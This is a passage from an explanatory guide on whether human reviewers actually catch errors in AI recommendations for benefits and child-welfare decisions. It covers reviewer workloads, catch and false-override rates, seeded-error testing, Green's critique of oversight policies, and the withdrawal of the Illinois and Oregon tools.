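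Anyone who doubts the summary of a barring referral can check it against the documents. After a home visit, the draft note may be the only lasting record of what a child said, unless the council keeps the recording. For example, a child might tell a social worker, "Mum doesn't eat so that we can", and the draft might read "Mother is not eating regularly". The draft leaves out that the mother goes hungry to feed her children, and implies that she may have a health problem. Only the social worker who was in the room can correct that, and only while she remembers the conversation. A supervisor or judge who reads the note a month later has no reason to doubt it.

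Social workers should therefore check these drafts on the same day, and councils should subtract the checking time from the time the tool saves. When a child's statement could affect a decision about them, the note should keep the child's own words. The institute also wants the government to make councils publish transparency records for these tools, like the one the DBS published. Records like the DBS's would show outsiders where councils use the tools, but not how often the notes are wrong.

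### How many reviewers the work takes

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban note that agencies often turn to AI for efficiency, so the systems produce very large numbers of decisions. An agency should work out how many reviewers it will need before it buys the software.

If a benefits tool makes 12,000 recommendations a month and a proper review takes 12 minutes, including reading the claim, comparing the documents and writing a line of reasons, the reviews take 2,400 hours a month. A full-time reviewer might have 130 hours a month for cases after leave, meetings and training, so the office needs about 18.5 full-time reviewers. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) assumes that an experienced SNAP reviewer costs $40 an hour in wages and benefits. At that rate, those 2,400 hours would cost $96,000 a month, or $8 per recommendation.

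Some cases will need a second review. If one recommendation in twenty gets one, and each takes 20 minutes, the office needs another 200 hours of reviewer time, or one and a half more people.

Suppose the office hires only six reviewers. Together they have 780 hours, or 3.9 minutes for each recommendation. The office saves almost $65,000 a month compared with full staffing and can still say that a person reviews every case.

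Chohlas-Wood cites a state in which experienced caseworkers took just under five minutes to check a SNAP case for errors in income alone. When the state tried checking other parts of the case as well, it took about seven and a half. At four minutes a case, six reviewers could therefore nearly check everyone's income, but they would have no time for rent, household members or phone calls. If a specialist rings the warehouse and spends 16 minutes on Rosa's claim, she uses up the time for three other people. An agency in this position should either call its review an income check or stop trying to review everything.

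### Sending reviewers to the likeliest errors

Chohlas-Wood's November 2026 simulation is about how to choose which cases get preauthorization review, in which an experienced worker double-checks a caseworker's preliminary decision before the state pays any benefits. States don't have the resources to double-check every case.

A risk score estimates how likely a case is to contain a payment error but not where the error is, so the reviewer has to search for it. An AI flag points to a specific possible mistake, such as wages that don't match the pay stub. In the system Chohlas-Wood imagines, a language model would read the case file and compare it with the caseworker's entries and the state's written policy.

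Chohlas-Wood simulated what reviewers would correct under each method, using federal quality-control records for fiscal 2024 in which auditors had already found the errors. The simulation used an actual risk model, trained on data from the two previous years, but no language model read any files. Chohlas-Wood instead generated the flags by applying probabilities to the recorded errors, and also assumed the reviewers' speed and success.

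| Assumption | Review by risk score | Review by AI flag |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer checks | A whole category, such as earned income | One possible error |
| Time | 10 minutes per category | 5 minutes per flag |
| Chance of correcting an error that is there | 50% | 80% |
| How well the method points to errors | Ranks cases only | Flags 80% of errors visible in the file; 20% of flags are false |

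In a third, combined method, reviewers check all the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the unflagged cases in order of risk.

The simulation covered 27 states (counting the District of Columbia) whose error rates were at or above the 6 percent threshold for sharing benefit costs. The combined method brought 26 of them below 6 percent, risk scores alone 25, and flags alone 19. In the 25 states that both the combined method and risk scores alone brought below 6 percent, risk scores alone cost about seven times as much at the median. These costs cover review labour but not building or running the AI.

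A rough calculation shows how much of that gap comes from the assumptions in the table, which already make checking flags far more efficient than searching categories. A reviewer can check 12 flags in an hour. If 80 percent are real and she corrects 80 percent of those, she fixes between seven and eight errors. In the same hour she can search six categories. If all six contained an error, she would fix three errors, and if a third of them did, she would fix one.

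When Chohlas-Wood tested other figures, the combined method's advantage shrank but didn't disappear. If reviewers found errors in 80 percent of ordinary searches instead of half, risk scores cost 2.8 times as much as the combined method. If each flag took ten minutes instead of five, risk scores cost 4.2 times as much. In every variation, the combined method was cheaper in most of the states where both worked. That makes flags worth a pilot, but a state shouldn't base its budget on the combined method being seven times cheaper. Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that AI can find SNAP errors this reliably.

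Flags also miss errors that leave no trace in the file, such as a second job the applicant never mentions, and better AI won't change that. In Massachusetts, reviewers using flags alone ran out of errors that flags could detect before the state's error rate fell below 6 percent. The combined method does better because reviewers also search unflagged cases, but in its main version they don't search flagged cases any further. Reviewers who corrected a small flagged mistake in a household's rent would therefore miss its undisclosed job.

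Searching unflagged cases in order of risk, as the simulation does, can miss new kinds of error. The risk model learned from past errors, so it would put a new kind of error in an apparently safe group at the bottom of the list, which reviewers with limited time never reach. Agencies should therefore also check some unflagged cases at random, which is not part of Chohlas-Wood's proposal. Rereading the same papers won't reveal a job the household hasn't reported, so these checks have to be thorough, and therefore few. Federal quality control already works this way, with auditors interviewing the household again and collecting new information.

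The simulation doesn't measure wrongful denials, slower approvals or extra requests for documents, all of which matter to claimants. Chohlas-Wood wants real trials to measure processing times and the burden on applicants. A false flag costs the state about $3 if a reviewer dismisses it in five minutes, but if she sends Rosa a letter instead, Rosa may lose three weeks of food benefits.

With all this in mind, the office with six reviewers could divide its 780 hours like this, using invented caseloads:

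| Work in a month | Cases | Time each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed denials and reductions | 1,500 | 12 minutes | 300 |
| Full approvals with a specific flag | 3,000 | 5 minutes | 250 |
| Second opinions on disagreements | 300 | 20 minutes | 100 |
| Thorough random checks of unflagged approvals | 60 | 2 hours | 120 |
| Total | | | 770 |

The second opinions go to cases already in the first two rows. The remaining 7,440 approvals would go out without review. This is lawful only where software may approve claims or where, as in SNAP, an eligibility worker has already decided each case and the review is an additional check. Where the law requires a person to decide every case, the office has to hire the other twelve reviewers or handle fewer cases.

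The plan also depends on the number of proposed denials. Six people who did nothing else could review 3,900 a month at 12 minutes each. If the software proposed 5,000, the office would have to find more reviewers or change the settings so that the software proposed fewer. It should not cut the time per denial to nine minutes, which would happen by default if nobody had set a limit.

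## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

An agency that has enough reviewers and gives them enough time still has to find out whether they catch mistakes. Its software can easily report how often they override the tool, but that rate doesn't show whether they catch its errors. A rate as low as the Polish job-centre clerks' could mean that the tool is almost always right or that nobody is reading the files.

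The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) suggests tracking an error detection rate as well as the frequency of overrides. An agency can calculate a detection rate only if it knows which recommendations were wrong. It also needs to know how often its reviewers override correct recommendations.

### Two rates and a break-even point

Catch rate = wrong recommendations that reviewers correct ÷ all wrong recommendations

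False override rate = correct recommendations that reviewers wrongly change ÷ all correct recommendations

An error counts as caught only if the final result is right. Suppose Rosa should get $190 a month and the software proposes $90. A specialist who changes that to $120 has overridden the recommendation without correcting it.

In this invented example, a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong.

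| | Wrong recommendations | Correct recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Reviewers change | 35 (now right) | 60 (now wrong) | 95 |
| Reviewers accept | 65 (still wrong) | 840 (still right) | 905 |
| Rate | Catch rate 35% | False override rate 6.7% | Agreement 90.5% |
| Errors after review | 65 | 60 | 125 |

Without review there would have been 100 errors, so the reviewers added a net 25. They did better than chance, since they were about five times as likely to change a wrong recommendation as a correct one. But there were nine correct recommendations for every wrong one, so review would have reduced errors only if the catch rate had been more than nine times the false override rate.

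If the false override rate stays at 6.7 percent, the catch rate has to rise above 60 percent for review to reduce the number of errors. If the catch rate stays at 35 percent, the false override rate has to fall below 3.9 percent. Smaller improvements in both would also be enough. For example, a catch rate of 50 percent and a false override rate of 5 percent would leave 95 errors.

Reviewers find it harder to improve on a more accurate tool. Suppose an update cuts the number of wrong recommendations from 100 to 20, but reviewers still correct the same share of wrong recommendations and wrongly change the same share of right ones. They would now correct seven errors and create about 65, so review would raise the total from 20 to about 78. An agency should therefore redo this calculation after every update.

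### Why more suspicion doesn't help

Managers who see a low catch rate may simply tell staff to question the tool more. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology about how people tell a signal from noise, helps to predict what would happen. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the theory to people who monitor AI, and notes that poor attention, motivation or training can stop them noticing the relevant clues. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply it to checking an AI's work. (They are developing a commercial test of such skills.)

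The theory distinguishes between how well reviewers can tell wrong recommendations from correct ones and how readily they override recommendations. The usual measure of the first is d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate), where z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. Someone who overrides at random scores 0, and the reviewers in the table score about 1.1.

Suppose the reviewers' ability stays at 1.1 but they become more suspicious, and their false override rate rises to 15 percent. The theory's standard model predicts that their catch rate would improve to 53 percent but total errors would rise to 182. If they instead override only when nearly certain, with a false override rate of 1 percent, they would catch just 11 percent and leave 98 errors, which is about the fewest they can achieve by changing only how readily they override. Real reviewers won't follow the model exactly,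 but the office would probably gain more by putting the pay stubs on the screen than by reminding reviewers again to be vigilant.

### When a wrongful denial counts for more

The two rates count all errors equally. Suppose that 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations would deny an eligible person and 40 would approve an ineligible one. Two offices review the recommendations, each with the catch rate and false override rate from the table above.

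A lenient office corrects 30 of the wrongful denials but only five of the wrongful approvals. It also turns 50 correct denials into approvals and ten correct approvals into denials. A suspicious office corrects five wrongful denials and 30 wrongful approvals, and it turns ten correct denials into approvals and 50 correct approvals into denials.

| | No review | Lenient office | Suspicious office |
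|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 60 | 40 | 105 |
| Wrongful approvals | 40 | 85 | 20 |
| All errors | 100 | 125 | 125 |
| Harm, if a wrongful denial counts three times as much | 220 | 205 | 335 |

If a wrongful denial counts three times as much as a wrongful approval, review does more good than harm in the lenient office but serious harm in the suspicious one. The good and harm in the lenient office balance at a weight of 2.25. Agencies should therefore calculate both rates separately for proposed denials and proposed approvals.

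Peh and colleagues give a formula for how strong the evidence should be before a reviewer overrides a recommendation. If one in ten recommendations is wrong and all errors are equally harmful, the evidence should be at least nine times as likely to appear when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right. If a wrongful denial is three times as harmful as a wrongful approval, that ratio falls to three for overturning a proposed denial and rises to 27 for overturning a proposed approval. Nobody can derive the relative harm of the two errors from data. The agency's leaders should set it before they see the results, when they are less tempted to pick a number that makes the review look good.

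### A trial before launch

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast checklists with practical tests. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that reviewers attended a course and have a stop button, but only a test shows whether they would notice a wrong output and do something about it. Langer and colleagues warn that tests are expensive, need people trained in research methods, and may have to be repeated whenever the system or the staff changes. They suggest adding a test when a checklist gives unclear results. That is too cautious for benefit denials, because an office can meet every checklist requirement and still miss most errors. The time required of reviewers is also manageable, since 200 test cases at 12 minutes each take 40 hours.

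Before launch, the agency can test reviewers on closed cases for which experienced specialists have agreed on the right answer. It randomly assigns reviewers to decide the cases with or without the tool's recommendation, and includes enough cases that the tool gets wrong to test whether reviewers catch its errors. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, likewise want benefits agencies to measure how accurate their staff are without the AI, instead of relying on the vendor's promises.

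The group without recommendations also shows how many people the tool could have misled. In the earlier example, 20 in 100 specialists denied a claim like Rosa's without a flag, and 50 in 100 denied it with a wrong one. Of the 80 who would have approved the claim on their own, the flag therefore misled 30, or three in eight. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses this ratio of actual to possible change, and calculates it separately for correct and wrong advice. (It calls accepting correct advice a "hit", whereas Peh and colleagues use the word for correcting an error, so published hit rates are easy to misread.)

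The trial should also record whether reviewers use the tool. In 1989 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) piloted an "expert system" that told its telephone staff which questions to ask taxpayers. Preliminary results suggested a 21 percent improvement in accuracy. But according to Ho and colleagues, federal auditors found that the IRS hadn't considered whether staff used the system properly, or at all, and the White House budget office refused to fund it without more testing.

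A short trial can't show how staff will behave after six months. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that people in his own experiments relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors. He wants agencies to test whether users still notice failures after using a system for a long time, which means testing during ordinary work.

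### Seeding errors without harming anyone

A *seeded error* is a known mistake that the agency places in a test case to measure how often reviewers catch such mistakes. The safest test case is a copy of a closed file with new names and dates. It arrives in the reviewer's ordinary queue with nothing to mark it as a test, and the software blocks any payment, letter or referral that the decision would trigger. If the reviewer phones the employer listed in the file, a tester takes the call.

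An agency should never seed an error in a live claim, even if it plans to reverse the result that evening, because the reversal might fail. To use current cases, it can have another specialist decide the real claim and send the answer before giving the reviewer a copy with a false flag.

The EDPS recommends such tests only where they don't harm individuals or the reviewers' performance. A hotline shouldn't put test reports in the queue on a busy night, because screening them would delay reports about real children. Staff should know that some cases are tests, but not which ones, and the agency should count the tests as part of the workload. It also has to keep them out of its statistics and any data that might later be used to train the tool.

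The errors in test files should be realistic. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, has two suitable examples. In one, a misplaced comma makes an amount so large that the software flags possible fraud. In the other, an address field is blank because the person's address is protected. Some test files should contain a mistake but no flag, like the childcare receipt on page four, to measure what reviewers miss when the software doesn't alert them.

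The agency can add a false statement to an AI summary or delete a true one, such as a grandmother's offer to take the child. It should edit the finished summary rather than ask the AI to include the error. When Peh and colleagues told a language model to state a falsehood about the material, it refused all five times, and its explanations sometimes revealed the trick.

The tests also need to include correct recommendations that look wrong, such as one involving a $310 gap that looks like overtime but comes from a second job. Peh and colleagues argue that a test that scores only the errors reviewers catch rewards them for being suspicious.

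The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, suggests "mystery shopping", which means giving reviewers deliberately misleading information when they disagree with the AI, presumably to see whether they stick to a sound judgement under pressure.

Test cases should be rare. If every tenth file is a test, staff will be more alert than usual and the results will overstate how many errors they normally catch. An office with 12,000 recommendations a month could spread 200 seeded errors over a quarter, or about one in every 180 files.

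### How many test cases are enough

The usual 95 percent margin of error for a catch rate *p* measured on *n* seeded errors is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). With 50 seeded errors, a measured rate of 35 percent has a margin of about 13 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 48 percent. The margin falls to about 7 points with 200 errors, and halving it again would take 800. The real uncertainty is larger if the tests reuse the same few errors or include only a few reviewers.

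Fifty seeded errors can still be enough to show that review is failing. In the worked example, reviewers needed a catch rate above 60 percent to break even, and a result of 35 percent on 50 seeded errors clearly rules that out. An office needs far more than 200 seeded errors to tell whether training raised the rate from 35 to 42 percent.

Managers cannot use any of these numbers to rank individual reviewers. If 18 reviewers share 200 seeded errors, each sees about 11, and the difference between catching three of them and catching five is mostly luck.

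The ICO advises organisations to write a test plan that includes the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance. Writing the plan before the test makes it harder to explain away a bad result.

### Independent second review of a random sample

Seeded errors measure how reviewers handle mistakes that the agency thought of. To find other mistakes, a second reviewer should decide a random sample of real cases without seeing the recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. The sample should include accepted and overridden recommendations, approvals and denials, and cases without a flag.

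SNAP denials need particular attention because the payment error rate that states worry about doesn't count wrongful denials. Ho and colleagues cite separate federal figures for 2023, in which nearly half of SNAP denials were improper or lacked adequate notice. Federal quality control already rechecks a sample of SNAP cases, but no one can tell from those checks what a state's human reviewers contributed unless the state recorded what its software recommended.

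The EDPS gives 10 percent as an example of a sampling rate for decision logs. In an office with 12,000 recommendations a month, reviewing a sample of that size at 12 minutes per case would occupy nearly two full-time reviewers. Precision depends mostly on the number of cases rather than their share of the total, so a large office could sample 300 a month in 60 hours. If a tenth of the recommendations are wrong, those 300 cases give the false override rate to within about 3 points. But they include only about 30 wrong recommendations, so the catch rate is uncertain by 17 points. Random second review therefore works well for measuring false overrides, but seeded errors are a better way to measure the catch rate.

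Second reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose they misjudge 5 percent of the cases in the worked example. Of the 905 recommendations that the first reviewers accepted, they would correctly identify 62 as wrong and mislabel 42 good ones as wrong, so about 40 percent of the apparent missed errors would be the second reviewers' mistakes. A third person should settle every disagreement before the agency counts it as a missed error.

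### Comparing groups of claimants and families

An overall catch rate of 35 percent could mean 45 percent for claimants who write in English and 25 percent for those who need an interpreter. The agency should compare both rates across groups and check whether the tool is wrong more often for some of them.

Paired test files make the comparison fairer. At Maya's hotline, two copies of a closed report could be identical except that one describes a married couple and the other a young single father. Both copies carry the same wrongly high score, and each goes to different supervisors. The supervisors show selective adherence if they correct the score much more often for the couple than for the father.

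Such comparisons require many cases. With 100 seeded errors per group, a gap of less than about 13 percentage points could easily be due to chance. An agency would need about 370 per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 35 and 45 percent. A small county may therefore have to pool its tests with neighbours or accept that it can detect only large differences.

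### When nobody knows the right answer

A benefits office can look up whether overtime counts as regular income, but a child welfare hotline usually never learns whether closing a report was right. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness requirements have the same problem.

The office can still plant factual errors. It might attach another family's court record to a practice report, or remove three earlier reports so that a score of 16 becomes a 6. The resulting score is wrong whatever later happens to the child. This deliberately recreates the Allegheny County database fault in a practice file. For a placement tool, the office might rank a home that doesn't accept boys of Daniel's age first.

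For questions of judgement, five experienced screeners could each read old reports without the scores. The agency would keep the reports on which at least four agree, give them to other staff with a misleading score, and count how often those staff follow the score instead of the panel's answer. It should call the result agreement with experts, not accuracy, because five people from the same office may make the same mistakes. Reports on which the panel disagrees are also useful, since they show where the county's policy is unclear.

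The agency can also check how staff reached a decision, for example whether the supervisor read the teacher's account, opened the family's earlier reports, and rang the caller back about anything ambiguous.

### Warning signs in routine data

Between tests, the agency can check its logs for signs that reviewers may be missing errors. Each sign could have an innocent explanation, so none proves that review has failed.

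| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews take seconds | Staff read the file earlier or on another screen | Record when they open each document |
| Many decisions have the same written reason | Many claims have the same simple problem | Look up the pages that staff cite |
| A few people make nearly all the overrides | They get the hardest cases | Give everyone the same test cases |
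| Appeals reverse many decisions | Claimants brought new evidence | See whether the original file already contained the answer |

Some review times are too short for the reviewer to have read the file. For example, Fast Company's *The cost of hollowing out human accountability* mentions 1.2 seconds to deny a health insurance claim. For benefits claims, the agency can time a few careful specialists and investigate any review that took far less time than the fastest of them.

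If three of 18 reviewers make most of the overrides, they may be the only ones reading the files, although managers may assume that they are the problem. The ICO asks organisations to log overrides with reasons, and to have a way to re-review decisions in case there is "one rogue human reviewer". Agencies should be equally ready to re-review the decisions of someone who has accepted 4,000 recommendations in a row.

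### Why appeals undercount errors

People who misunderstand the letter or trust the computer may never appeal, and people the agency overpays have no reason to. Okwei (2026), in *Compliance Is Not Protection*, points out that a claimant may not learn that an automated tool shaped the outcome.

In the lenient office above, 40 people were wrongly denied and 85 wrongly approved. If ten of the 40 appeal and six win, the appeal records include only six of the office's 125 errors. The office might truthfully tell its legislature that appeals overturned only six of 1,000 decisions, but that figure would be almost useless for judging how many decisions were wrong.

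The share of appeals that succeed is hard to interpret too. It may be high because reviewers are careless or because only people with strong cases appeal. If the agency writes clearer letters, appeals may increase even if its decisions stay the same. Ho and colleagues conclude that individual appeals probably do little to improve the accuracy of a whole system. Appeals can still help the agency test reviewers, because the correct answer is known once a denial is reversed. The agency can look up the recommendation and evidence the reviewer saw, then use a disguised copy of the case as the next seeded error.

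### What public agencies have published

It is hard to find a public agency that publishes how often its staff catch errors in the AI recommendations they review about benefits or children. The nearest precedent is the IRS's much older practice of testing the tax advice it gives by phone.

In 1978 a congressional committee asked federal auditors to check whether the IRS gave callers correct answers. Ho and colleagues report that about 87 percent of the answers in a small first sample were right, but only 79 percent when staff referred the caller to a specialist. The IRS often objected to the auditors' methods in later rounds, and in 1988 it set up its own programme of test calls, which the auditors found reliable the following year. The programme still runs, and the IRS reported 90.4 percent accuracy on tax-law questions in 2023.

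These calls measure advice, not the review of a machine's recommendations. But they use questions with known answers, they put no taxpayer at risk, and the agency has run them for more than 35 years. State phone lines for SNAP and unemployment insurance have no comparable system. In 2021, outside researchers had to make 2,000 calls to government offices to find out that fewer than 40 percent of calls to unemployment agencies reached a live person.

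## What to do when review does not work

Suppose an agency finds that its reviewers catch 35 percent of wrong recommendations but need to catch 60 percent to break even. Because the tool is still running, the agency should first limit the harm. It should stop letting the tool's flags hold payments and reopen recent denials of the kind reviewers got wrong. It then has five options.

| Option | What speaks for it | When it is a poor choice |
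|---|---|---|
| Repair the review | Missing documents and rushed reviews are fairly easy to fix | Reviewers still miss errors when they have the documents and the time |
| Narrow the tool's use | Errors often cluster, for example in claims with overtime | Errors are spread across all kinds of case |
| Move the person to another step | A specialist who phones Rosa before the software compares her wages may prevent the wrong flag | Nobody would then examine the denial |
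| Automate, with strong appeals | Reviewers may be making an accurate tool's results worse | The decision needs judgement, or few people appeal |
| Withdraw the tool | Staff may do as well without it, or the rule may be wrong for everyone | The old process is worse and nobody plans to improve it |

An agency should usually try to repair the review first, but set a deadline. It could put the pay stubs on the screen, retest after three months, and choose another option if the catch rate is below a target set in advance. Without a deadline, it can spend years trying to improve the review while the errors continue.

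Appeals are a weak replacement for review unless many more people use them. To match reviewers who catch 35 percent of wrongful denials, the agency would need more than a third of wrongly denied claimants to appeal. It would probably have to phone everyone it refuses, keep paying claimants during the appeal, and have an official look at each case afresh.

### Green's argument against relying on review

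Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that repair will achieve much. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examines 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings from around the world. The argument has four premises:

1. Governments treat human oversight as the safeguard that makes a risky algorithm acceptable.
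2. People cannot do the overseeing that these policies ask of them.
3. The policies therefore make flawed algorithms look safe without making them safer.
4. They also shift blame from the leaders and vendors responsible for an algorithm to the frontline staff who use it.

Green concludes that governments should stop relying on human oversight for protection and make agencies justify each algorithm before they adopt it.

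The first premise is largely right. Of the 41 documents Green reviewed, 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress staff discretion and seven require "meaningful" human input. The sample was not random, and ten of the documents concern controversial American risk tools, so the counts don't show how common each approach is. But agencies do argue this way. Allegheny County, for example, said its hotline tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their discretion.

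For the second premise, Green cites London police who judged facial-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were, and American judges who often overrode recommendations to release defendants and were harsher when the defendant was Black. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a further, structural problem in 1983. Organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge the machine's work.

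The SNAP chatbot trial, in which caseworkers caught about one wrong suggestion in five, supports Green's argument. The best contrary evidence comes from Allegheny County, where screeners overrode wrong mandatory flags more often than correct ones. Green mentions the Allegheny study in half a sentence and contrasts it with another in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse.

Poor design may also explain many of the failures. Polish job-centre clerks had too little time, and Dutch childcare officials got flags without reasons. Bainbridge's problem is less serious when reviewers can find information the tool doesn't have. A specialist who phones the warehouse about Rosa's overtime doesn't have to predict anything better than the software does. Green accepts that the extent to which better design could help is an "open empirical question", and sees promise in having people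 record a first judgement before they see the algorithm's output. The second premise is therefore too strong as a claim about what people can do, but it is a good starting assumption for an agency that has never tested its reviewers.

Green's main example for the third premise is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that, when sentencing people, judges may consider a score that predicts reoffending as long as it does not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

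The criticism of the court is fair, but a child-welfare office can avoid the contradiction by stating what the score may change. In Douglas County, a team contacted colleagues before closing a report because of a score of 20. This was a useful effect, and people still made the decision. It is also hard to prove that a promise of human review caused an agency to adopt a bad tool, because the agency might have bought it anyway.

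Part of the third premise would hold even if reviewers were perfect. Reviewers who correct all of a tool's mistakes still cannot make an unjust use of it acceptable, and their success would make the tool harder to oppose. A family that objects to the county using old court records to predict its future will not be reassured by a supervisor's careful check of the prediction.

### The moral crumple zone

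The fourth premise draws on what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, after which much of the blame fell on pilots who had suddenly had to take over from the autopilot.

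Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detective should have investigated properly, but department leaders had chosen to use a system with that error rate.

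Blame sometimes reaches beyond frontline staff, as when the Dutch government resigned over its handling of childcare benefits. But when a single family loses its benefits, there is no public inquiry, and the blame is likely to fall on the specialist whose name is on the letter.

An agency can guard against this when it investigates mistakes. Before judging the specialist who wrongly denied Rosa's claim, it should find out what the specialist had on her screen, how much time she had and what she could change without permission. She is responsible if she had the documents and the time but never opened the file. If she had four minutes and no pay stubs, the report should name the manager who approved those conditions.

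### Proof and public approval before adoption

Green's alternative has two stages. In the first, the agency publishes a written case for the tool. The agency must show that using the tool wouldn't cross a "red line", such as violating basic rights, and then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous, open tests, software can do most of the work. In mixed cases, people should decide alone by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

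If the agency wants people to oversee the tool, it must also test whether they can. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, and monitoring after launch. The burden of proving that oversight works falls on the agency, not on its critics.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body decides. Green models this stage on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it. State and federal agencies could instead publish a proposal, take comments and respond to them, as they do for new regulations.

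Maya's hotline would be a mixed case at best, because the decision needs judgement. The county would need evidence like the Colorado trial before it showed anyone a score. The first stage is a reasonable requirement for any tool that can lead to a denial or an investigation, though small counties would have to share the cost of the experiments.

Public approval is harder to assess. Council members may know little about error rates, and they can approve a bad tool or reject a good one. But a vote lets people question whether the agency should use the tool at all, which testing the reviewers doesn't address. One gap in Green's proposal is that the agency must justify a new tool but not the process it already uses, which may be worse.

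### When the system alone might do better

When review fails, some people want to remove the reviewer. If a tool is right far more often than the staff who check it, their overrides can do more harm than good, and the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues is consistent with this. Green rejects letting algorithms operate alone as a general answer, but accepts that too much human involvement can make decisions worse when the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion.

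Before a benefits or child-welfare agency acts on this argument, it should be able to show, among other things, that someone knows the right answers. Most hotline decisions don't meet that condition.

The agency should have compared the tool alone with the tool plus reviewers who had enough time, the original documents and permission to call people. Otherwise, it has shown only that the tool outperforms poor human review. It should also count wrongful denials separately.

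Even a careful comparison on closed files can underrate reviewers. Rosa's file doesn't record what she would have said on the phone, so the comparison doesn't measure the benefit of calling her. If the agency removes the specialist, Rosa also loses the chance to explain the overtime to someone before she loses any money. The agency would have to give her another way to explain it, and show that people like her use it.

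Finally, someone has to notice when a tool stops being accurate. The Australian software that kept cancelling job seekers' payments followed a rule that was correct until Parliament changed the law.

A benefits office might be able to show all this for renewals at the full amount, where the law allows software to decide them. Showing it for denials would be much harder, because the claimant's explanation often matters. Nobody has evidence close to this standard for hotline screening or foster placement, so if review fails in either area, the agency should repair it or withdraw the tool.

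### How three agencies withdrew their tools

Illinois, Oregon and Amsterdam each dropped a tool whose output people were supposed to check. None of them cited a failed test of its reviewers as the reason.

Illinois's child-welfare department used Rapid Safety Feedback, from the nonprofit Eckerd Connects and its partner Mindshare, to score children reported to its hotline on a scale of 1 to 100. The state described the score as the risk of death or severe injury within two years. *DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017), quoting the Chicago Tribune, reports that more than 4,100 children scored 90 or higher and that 369 were given a "100 percent" chance of death or severe injury. The alerts overwhelmed caseworkers. Semaj Crosby, a 17-month-old who was found dead in April 2017 after at least ten abuse investigations, had not received a high score.

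In December 2017 the department's director said the program "didn't seem to be predicting much", according to Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017). The Chronicle of Social Change reports that the state awarded the contract without competitive bids.

Eckerd Connects replied that the state had supplied faulty data, and that a score showed how closely a case resembled past tragedies, not the chance of another. It called the wording on the state's screens confusing. It said it recommended giving the scores to experienced professionals trained on the model, who would re-examine cases with frontline caseworkers. So the vendor had counted on expert review, but in Illinois the alerts reached caseworkers who couldn't cope with them.

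The evidence against the model itself was weaker than the headlines suggested. Any model will miss some deaths. The 4,100 flagged children were just under 3 percent of the roughly 150,000 cases analysed. If they included only about 3 percent of the children who later died or were seriously injured, the scores were no better than chance. If they included half, the scores were valuable despite missing Semaj. Illinois could have checked by counting how many of the children who died or were seriously injured had been flagged. It was still right to stop showing caseworkers scores of "100 percent", because those scores did not mean that harm was certain.

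Oregon planned its human review more carefully. Its Safety at Screening Tool, introduced in 2018, gave hotline screeners two scores from 1 to 4, one for the chance that the child would be removed from home if the state investigated and one for the chance of a later investigation if it didn't. In a 2019 report, the state's Department of Human Services said that it expected expert staff to override the model from time to time and that such tools should never be the only basis for critical decisions. To limit automation bias, the department trained screeners, showed them the scores only after they had entered the hotline report, and planned to track whether they manipulated the data.

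The department also adjusted the score thresholds for different racial and ethnic groups. Before the adjustment, the removal model's error rate for one group could be more than twice the rate for another; afterwards the largest gap was about a third.

But many of the people whose discretion was supposed to protect families were new to the work. Oregon was merging its local hotlines into one at the time, and Oregon DHS's *Safety at Screening Research Brief* reports that the state had to hire about 70 percent of the new hotline's staff from outside child welfare.

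In May 2022 Oregon's Department of Human Services told staff that, after "extensive analysis", it would try to reduce disparities in who gets investigated by dropping its AI screening tool. Ho and Burke (2022), in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*, report that a spokesman declined to give details of the analysis or the disparities. The announcement came weeks after the Associated Press had reported on racial disparities in Allegheny County's tool, which had inspired Oregon's. Oregon switched to the manual Structured Decision Making assessment. Without the analysis, outsiders can't tell whether the scores were unfair, whether screeners used them unfairly, or whether the new process is any better.

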